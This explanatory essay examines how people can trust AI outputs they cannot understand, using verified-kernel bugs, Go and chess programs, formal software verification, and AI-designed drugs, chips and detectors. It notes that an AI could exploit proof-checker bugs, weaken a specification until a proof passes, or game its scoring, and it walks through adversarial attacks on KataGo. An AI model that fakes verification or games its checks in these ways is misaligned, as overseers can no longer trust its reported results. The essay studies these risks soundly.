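The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted it.

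*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains what went wrong. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "whole number", and the kernel checks that the types fit together. When one definition sits inside another in a certain way, the kernel rewrites the inner one as a simpler auxiliary definition. If the inner definition had a parameter that its contents never used, the rewriting dropped that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression that filled it. Somebody could put an ill-typed expression there and derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

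Nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug. The AI-assisted proof filled the gap in Lean's kernel with an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but Kumar had used a slightly older version. He believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

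Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start either. But two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used a cybersecurity AI to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one the AI found. Because these bugs came from a deliberate search, nanoda still hadn't exposed a published false theorem, but it evidently has different weak points from the official kernel.

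Two checkers can give less protection than their separate error rates suggest, as the Collatz case shows. If each missed one flawed proof in a thousand, and did so independently, both would miss only one in a million. But an AI that knows of a bug in each checker can construct a proof that gets past both. Checkers may also share bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Writing checkers independently therefore matters more than having many of them.

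The computer scientist Joachim Breitner tried to remove this type of bug altogether. His checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The guarantee is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Con-ron also accepted the Riemann proof.

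Breitner built con-leche partly because some people worried that AI agents might look for bugs in Lean when a real proof was too hard. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he calls this concern theoretical and writes that he has never seen an agent do so unless asked to. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that exploited an undiscovered bug would presumably produce what looked like an ordinary proof.

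Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a few nonsensical lines that Lean displays as successfully checked. They exploit a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. A clean compile alone would therefore have been weaker evidence than it seemed, so the communities had good reason to give the exported proof to separate checkers.

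### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

Philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs long before AI could write them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by reducing it to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and having a computer work through them. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and see that it holds. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem means accepting something like an experimental result as part of mathematics.

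In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq. This largely removed the worry that Appel and Haken's programs contained a mistake, but it did not make the proof surveyable. Alpöge's proof is not surveyable either, and the grounds for believing it include facts about machines, such as that several programs ran and all accepted the same file. These facts are extremely well supported, probably better than most mathematicians' belief in a long paper that two referees have read, but Tymoczko was right that they are empirical.

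De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where they hold that a proof must be something people can understand and share. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because anyone can, in principle, check one alone and believe the theorem without taking another's word for it, though they grant that mathematicians often rely on one another in practice. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a similar view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he regards this as essentially an appeal to authority, and he would not say that he *knows* OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

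On the opposing view, the checks settle whether the theorem is true, and explanation can come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and then looked forward to work that would help explain its ideas. Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that a baffling proof may have equivalent versions that are easier for people to understand. He expects length to matter a great deal. An AI that never defines a pattern it uses a thousand times will write it out in full each time, and someone can shorten the proof by naming the pattern once.

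The early evidence partly supports him. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it. Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore see the outline of the argument but would still have to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

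Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of mathematics. Alpöge's proof is enough if the purpose is to find out which statements are true, but most of the work remains if it is to give people insight. Understanding also helps with correctness, because a mathematician who follows an argument will usually notice if it proves something other than the result named in the title. When nobody follows the argument, people have to catch any such mistake by reading the statement.

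### Proofs about software

In the 1970s the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to proving programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, explain it to each other and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, notes that people no longer fully understand the programs AI agents write for them, so they need some other assurance, and that AI also makes the proofs faster to produce. De Millo and his colleagues were right that few people would read such proofs, but a kernel can check them, and people can concentrate the social process on the specification, which is much shorter.

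In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

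The specifications came from existing test programs, each of which feeds data into part of a library to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the guarantee. For a library that decodes images, the guarantee would be that if the test program is compiled for a RISC-V processor, runs on a mathematical model of that processor and of Linux, and receives any input smaller than 64 megabytes, it will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

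Within those limits, the guarantee is far stronger than any test. The proof covers every possible input below 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. It does not cover a 65-megabyte image, the parts of the library that this test program never uses, or the same library compiled for the different type of processor in most laptops. It also doesn't establish that the decoder produces the right image, because a decoder that turned every photograph into a blank square could still exit normally every time.

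Other researchers are easing some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole program running under Linux on x86, which is much more widely used than RISC-V. Both projects verify compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

A proof that the program never crashes would not have helped the bank whose payment program diverts money when given one particular reference number, because the program can divert money without crashing. The bank would need a proof of a different specification, for example that every accepted payment goes to the account it names. That proof would cover every reference number, including the one that testers would almost certainly never try. The program could still send customers' details to a stranger, unless the bank had also thought to forbid that in the specification.

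An AI can write the specification too, but then somebody has to check it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how the head of Claude Code asked Claude to formalize some of Anthropic's software and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't show whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only the formal model and the specification behind it. Their company sells formal verification, so it benefits if customers worry about specifications, but the misstated theorems in mathematics support their point.

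### Specifying "no disaster"

Suppose the manager with the forty-step plan for the company's computers asks the AI to prove that it causes no disaster. Somebody first has to state that claim as exactly as Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis. "Nobody dies in the ten years after the plan begins" is false because some people will die whatever the company does, just as the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that didn't exclude zero was false. "Nobody dies who would otherwise have lived" is closer, but proving it would need a model of what everyone affected would have done with and without the plan. Engineers can model a RISC-V processor because it follows a published design, but no such design exists for the company's employees, its customers or the people who might attack its network.

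Deaths are also only one kind of disaster, and the manager was worried about losing control of the AI. The AI could prove something narrower but still useful, such as that the repair program never changes a file outside one folder. But if it can't prove the statement the manager wants, it will be somewhat tempting to keep weakening the statement until a proof succeeds. The result could resemble the version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a one-line proof, which is correct but establishes much less than people think.

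Better AI provers don't remove this difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant for more than a century before anyone could prove it, but nobody has a comparable definition of disaster.

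## Superhuman game moves: judging a choice by its results

A board game has an exact definition of success, so people can judge a program by whether it wins, even when they can't understand its moves. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the London company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory and can capture a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

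### Move 37

On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Strong players traditionally avoided this so early in a game because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a top professional commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his co-commentator Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. Lee took unusually long to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, was puzzled at first but soon called the move beautiful.

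One of AlphaGo's neural networks, trained on human games to predict what a person would play, gave this move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose it anyway because its search, which tries out continuations and estimates who will win, favoured it. The 1 in 10,000 figure therefore measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said afterwards that AlphaGo had rated its chances of winning as high from about the middle of the game, when the commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead.

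AlphaGo won the game, and professionals found an explanation for move 37. AlphaGo, playing Black, had given up some territory at the side for influence over the centre, where the stone worked well with its others. The win alone would have been weak evidence that move 37 was good, since AlphaGo made more than a hundred moves and Lee could have lost because of any of them.

In the fourth game, Lee played the surprising move, at move 78. AlphaGo answered badly while still estimating its chance of winning at about 70%. A few moves later the estimate fell sharply, and AlphaGo played a run of poor moves and lost. A reviewer who had learned from the second game to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have approved these too.

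### Perfect moves that nobody can explain

In some chess positions, people can be certain that a move is best and still have no idea why. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. They start from all the checkmates and work backwards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. The computers apply these two rules until they can label no more positions, and the rest are draws. The finished table gives the result of every position and usually the number of moves needed to reach it.

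One of these wins takes 549 moves, if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier, shorter example that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. The computer stored only results, so it has no hidden rationale to reveal, and there may be no shorter explanation for a move than the complete tree of replies to it.

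A player can trust the table anyway, because the method covers every possible defence. In that respect the table is more like a machine-checked proof than AlphaGo's record. Full-size Go is far too large to solve this way. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who created KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, says that people have rigorously solved the game on a 5-by-5 board but not on a 7-by-7 one. He let KataGo study the 7-by-7 board for months, and it found a surprising move that gains Black a point over the sequences people had worked out since the 1990s. He considers the result a very strong program's guess, not a proof.

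Wu also built a guide to openings on the 9-by-9 board, where KataGo often estimates a player's chances of winning at around 70%. He points out that the program would give a definite result if it had solved those positions. AlphaGo's 70% in the fourth game was the same kind of estimate.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

AlphaGo's developers could not have predicted move 37, but they had some reason to expect a win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes this combination. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. An editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

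Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making them. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves when they made it better than any human, but they still knew it would try to win. As such a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

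An observer can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital illustrates this with a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue. Suppose the observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about either player's next move, but would bet on Deep Blue and against RandomBlue. A move to which the observer gave a 1% chance is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has some advantage the observer missed. A perfect reasoner could work out where each player's moves would lead, but people can't, so they also rely on what they know about how the player chooses.

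Judging a choice by its results makes sense for move 37, but it depends on conditions that games meet unusually well. It may not work for every output of a capable AI.

People know a Go program's goal. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to maximize its chance of winning, not its margin of victory, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Someone who thought it was maximizing its margin would have mistaken some of its safe moves for errors. If people are wrong about a stronger agent's goal, its strength is no reason to trust its choices, because they should expect it to succeed at something they didn't ask for.

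Games are also easy to repeat. Each one ends within hours, both sides accept the result, and a program can play thousands at once. A loss does almost no harm, and DeepMind learned about a weakness from losing the fourth game. Engineers can run repeated trials of physical designs too, usually at greater expense, but nobody can carry out a plan a few hundred times to find out how often it ends in disaster.

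### What a clean record proves

If a program has the same independent chance p of losing each game, the probability that it wins n games in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and this value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

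A thousand trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one of them fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 1.7 million more trials without another failure. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because an AI that makes 10,000 decisions a day would fail about once every hundred days.

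Famous records in Go look modest by this standard. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) calls the program ELF OpenGo superhuman because it won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The record is convincing evidence that ELF OpenGo was the better player, but a program that lost one such game in ten on average would still have about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of winning all 20. Master, a later version of AlphaGo, won 60 straight online games against professionals, which puts the upper bound on its loss rate at about 5%.

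The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that future cases resemble them. A tester learns little more from a thousand nearly identical games than from one. The bank's payment program, which diverts money for a single reference number, would almost certainly pass three million random tests. The testers would be right to conclude that it fails on fewer than one random payment in a million, but that rate doesn't apply to payments chosen by a thief who knows the number.

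### Opponents trained to find a weakness

By 2022 KataGo, which had trained on millions of games against itself, was far better at Go than any human. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it. The attacker started with random play and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's neural network about any position, but could not read the numbers inside the network.

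The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo played with little or no search. The researchers then added a rule against early passing and trained a new attacker, which exploited a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large group of stones in a loop, and KataGo did not detect the danger to the group until it was too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and it still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

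The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Yet in one test it won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that used no search and was about as strong as a top-100 European player. By the 3/n rule, its chance of losing to that opponent is below 0.3%. Someone who looked only at this record would think the attacker was an excellent player, but it had just learned to exploit one opponent's weakness.

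KataGo's own record was misleading in a similar way. It almost never lost to people who played normally, but it nearly always lost to an opponent that tried to create loops. Its failure rate depends on the opponent, so neither figure is the "true" one. The weakness hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, but it would matter a great deal to someone who had bet their savings on KataGo beating any opponent.

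Checking moves with a second Go program would have given little protection. The same attack sometimes worked, without retraining, on other leading programs, and human experts who learned the trick could beat several of them consistently. Programs by different developers shared the weakness, much as two of the Lean checkers shared a fault. In his interview, Wu suggests that the cause is a rule of thumb for telling whether a surrounded group can survive, which works for ordinary groups but fails for loops. Loops are so rare in normal play that training put little pressure on the networks to learn the exception.

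The episode supports the view that people can easily confirm a flaw once someone has found it, since a novice can learn to defend against the loop attack. But professionals had studied such programs for years without noticing the flaw.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's training began to include loop positions in December 2022, and it soon defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained an attacker to adapt to these defenses. It beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches. KataGo needs far fewer visits to play at a superhuman level. At 65,536 visits, the attacker won 27% of games, according to *Beyond the Board*, a more accessible account of the same work. KataGo's developer then added examples of the new attacks to its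 training, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

A different attacker avoided loops and got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This exploits a rule against repeating an earlier position. The rule affects very few positions, and KataGo's network had apparently learned to ignore it. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well when KataGo searched more.

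Tseng and colleagues also tried an arms race, in which attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. With a moderate amount of search, the final defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new attacker from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender. It won 81% of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, again with a loop. This attacker won just 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits, but the last attacker from the arms race still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

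One theory was that the fault lay in the type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might lose track of a large loop. To test this, the researchers trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program still lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it.

Combining the two types of network may help somewhat. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that a mixed design cut an attacker's success rate from about 70% to 24%. This is encouraging, but the arms race shows that a program can do much better against a known attacker than against one trained to beat it. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the troublesome loop positions correctly. He still considers the underlying problem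 unsolved, because there are too many combinations of shapes for hand-made examples to cover.

The attacks now require more resources, which is progress. A determined attacker's failed search for weaknesses also gives a reviewer much better evidence than the same number of ordinary games. It still doesn't provide an upper bound like 3/n, because nobody knows how likely the next attacker is to find what the last one missed. After nine rounds of attack and repair, the defender had an excellent record, but the researchers then trained one more opponent that beat it.

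### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

If people understood a program's moves, they could have reasons to approve them other than its record. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many familiar human concepts inside its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

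When AlphaZero examines a position, its network turns the board into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a set of weights, v, that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers at step t of the chosen and rejected lines, the condition is v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for all t. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The method picks the weights with the smallest total size that meet the condition, so that most are zero. The result is a candidate concept, though nobody yet knows what it means in chess terms.

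The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version about the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts fit AlphaZero's games no better than human games, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

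The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without labels or verbal explanations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

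| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king less safe, although the detour seems to waste time. In one continuation, White can therefore give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. Someone who can explain why the move works and what would make it fail fully comprehends it.

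The scores are weaker evidence of comprehension than that example, because a player can match AlphaZero's move without knowing the reason for it. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the new puzzles may have differed in difficulty and that the players may have learned only to expect counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions would have helped to separate that effect from real learning. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it.

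An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a player who apparently did not learn the concept of accepting a loss of material in return for space and active pieces. The player found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed the corresponding idea in the last. The researchers suggest that people give more weight than AlphaZero does to material and to the king's safety, and that this concept might need more examples.

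So at least some opaque choices have reasons that experts can learn, even when nobody can put those reasons into words beforehand. The study can't show how common such choices are, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program. The conditions were also favourable, because the pupils were among the best players in the world and saw the lines AlphaZero actually preferred, whereas chess players in other experiments had dishonest advisers.

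Go professionals have had much longer to learn from their programs. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly the outcomes for different groups and areas depend on one another, which they do more when players leave many fights unresolved. This measure rose towards the level of the strongest programs, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. AlphaGo can't be the whole reason, because the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. They also found that in close games, professionals make more errors as unresolved fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have learned to enter the kind of position that programs play well, but they still find it hard to play correctly.

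## Molecules, chips and circuits: testing designs whose workings are unknown

Testers can measure only some of the effects of a drug, a chip or a scientific instrument, whereas the score of a Go game covers everything the players care about. Medicine has the longest experience with this problem, because doctors have always prescribed some drugs without knowing how they work.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

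A drug's mechanism of action is the biological interaction that produces its effect, such as blocking a particular enzyme. The leaflet for modafinil, which keeps people awake, describes its mechanism as unknown. Aspirin dates from 1897, but the law professor Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt*, dates its explanation to 1995. Explanations can arrive in parts, however. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation.

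The US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require a company to know how its drug works. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the company must show that the drug is safe and has some efficacy, though it may be able to shorten or skip one phase of human trials if it understands the mechanism well.

Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the new drugs that the FDA and its European counterpart, the EMA, approved between 2013 and 2023. The mechanism was unclear for 49 of the FDA's 583 drugs (8.4%) and 12 of the EMA's 424 (2.8%). They see this as a sign that the FDA is more willing to accept drugs that people don't fully understand. The gap may also partly reflect which drugs companies submit in Europe, since the FDA alone approved 32 of the 49.

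Researchers may know which protein a drug binds to without knowing why that helps, so an unclear mechanism isn't quite the same as an unknown target. Still, the figures suggest that most new drugs have at least a partial rationale. The exceptions often result from how researchers search for drugs. Some choose a protein that seems to drive a disease and look for a molecule that acts on it. Others test many molecules on cells or animals and keep whatever works. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development* notes that researchers using this second method may still be looking for the target when human trials begin.

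### What each stage of testing can show

Laboratory tests show whether a molecule has the desired effect on cells or isolated proteins, and at what concentration, but not whether it will reach the right part of a living body or what the liver will turn it into. Companies also test candidates on a panel of other proteins to look for unintended effects. *The Missing Enzymes* reports that these panels vary widely because regulators set no clear requirements, and that companies often don't justify their choice of proteins well.

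Animal tests can reveal organ damage, but animals differ from people. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, at a five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six had organ failure within a day but survived. The developers knew which protein the antibody bound to, so knowing the mechanism didn't prevent the mistake.

The London trial was a phase 1 trial, in which researchers usually give a drug to a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose. Such trials can reveal severe reactions that appear quickly. The doctors in London had dosed all six volunteers before the first fell ill. Researchers testing risky new drugs now generally dose one person and wait before dosing others.

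In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, and researchers look for signs that it works. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients are randomly assigned the drug or an alternative, such as a dummy pill, so a clear difference in results is good evidence that the drug caused it, whatever the mechanism. But if 3,000 patients take the drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be one in a thousand, by the 3/n bound. Trials also often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses.

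Monitoring after approval covers everyone who takes the drug, which can be millions of people. Doctors are fairly likely to notice a rare and unusual reaction, but they may not suspect the drug if it causes more cases of a common illness. The painkiller rofecoxib went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel growths found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for longer than 18 months. Individual doctors could hardly have spotted the increase, because heart attacks are common.

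Regulators sometimes approve a drug before anyone has confirmed that it helps patients. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain. The company, Biogen, had stopped both its phase 3 trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed, and later analyses of the data were inconsistent. Lau and Seifert report that the EMA rejected the drug because of safety concerns and insufficient evidence that reducing plaques helps patients. The FDA required Biogen to confirm the benefit in a further trial, but Biogen abandoned the drug and the trial in 2024.

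This was almost the opposite of outcome-only review. The FDA relied on a theory of how the drug would help because the evidence of benefit was weak. A plausible rationale can therefore mislead reviewers too, so knowing a drug's target does not remove the need to measure its effects on patients.

### AI-designed antibiotics

AI that designs molecules supplies new candidates at the start of this process. There may be as many as 10^60 possible molecules, according to *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics*, and chemists can make only a tiny fraction of them. Generative models learn patterns from known molecules and use those patterns to propose new ones.

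In 2025 Krishnan and colleagues used such models to look for drugs against gonorrhoea and other infections. *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* describes how they screened more than 45 million compounds for promising fragments to build on, and also had the models design molecules without a starting fragment. This produced more than 36 million candidates. The researchers filtered these, partly for toxicity to three kinds of human cell, and tested 24 in the laboratory. Seven were active against bacteria. The two best, NG1 and DN1, killed drug-resistant bacteria and reduced infections in mice.

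Further experiments suggested that the two drugs disrupt functions associated with the bacterial membrane, in ways that differ from existing antibiotics. But the researchers could see without knowing the mechanism that the bacteria died and that infected mice had fewer of them. Mouse studies come before any human testing, so a reviewer can learn little from these results about safety in people.

Other researchers understood better how their molecules work. *Combating Antibacterial Resistance* describes a model that generated 104 new peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A second model predicted that 26 would be potent, and the researchers tested three, all of which worked. The most potent, P076, killed a drug-resistant hospital bacterium at very low concentrations and reduced infections in mice. The researchers also measured how tightly it binds to lipid A, a molecule in the bacterium's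 outer membrane. Another of the three inhibited five viruses, which tests on bacteria alone would not have revealed.

Generative models can also exploit weaknesses in how researchers score their designs. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization* notes that, without suitable constraints, they propose molecules that score well but are impractical or impossible to make. These proposals waste time but don't harm patients, because the molecules are never made. A molecule that is easy to make but has a harmful effect that the score doesn't measure would be much more dangerous, and people would have to find that effect in later tests.

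### Wireless chips with random-looking shapes

A group at Princeton University has used AI to design parts of chips for very high-frequency radio. At these frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip strongly affects how signals travel through it. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, by Karahan, Liu and colleagues, explains that human designers usually start from a few standard shapes and adjust them, which takes years of expertise. The Princeton software works backwards from the desired behaviour to a shape, and can depart from the standard ones.

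The results look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", according to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the software produced designs in hours that would have taken people weeks, and that the chips were more efficient than existing ones.

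An engineer can check such a part even if they can't interpret its shape. The part must carry signals between its connections with particular strengths and delays. The engineer can calculate these from the laws of electromagnetism, which apply to metal of any shape, and then measure them on a finished chip. That is enough to show whether the part works under the test conditions.

Sengupta's remark suggests that people lack a short account of why the pattern works and which parts of it matter. An engineer can often guess what a small manufacturing fault would do to a standard shape, but would have to simulate or measure each fault separately in a random-looking one. This matters more as the method spreads. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million project, led by Sengupta, to automate more of this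 work. The possible uses include self-driving cars and health care, where a faulty chip could injure someone.

### Detectors tested only in simulation

Krenn and colleagues confirmed the performance of their AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors entirely in simulation, using Finesse, a program that calculates how sensitive a layout is to gravitational waves of different frequencies. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* explains that they tested each layout at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, the search found layouts with extremely narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the tested frequencies. These layouts would have been nearly useless, since real signals also contain the frequencies in between. Reviewers could detect this flaw without understanding the design by testing it at frequencies the search hadn't used.

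To make the comparison with human designs fair, the researchers also had software adjust the settings of Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, for each purpose. An AI design could then outperform Voyager only if its layout was better. For signals from colliding neutron stars, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the adjusted Voyager. It could therefore detect the same events about 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large (4.1³).

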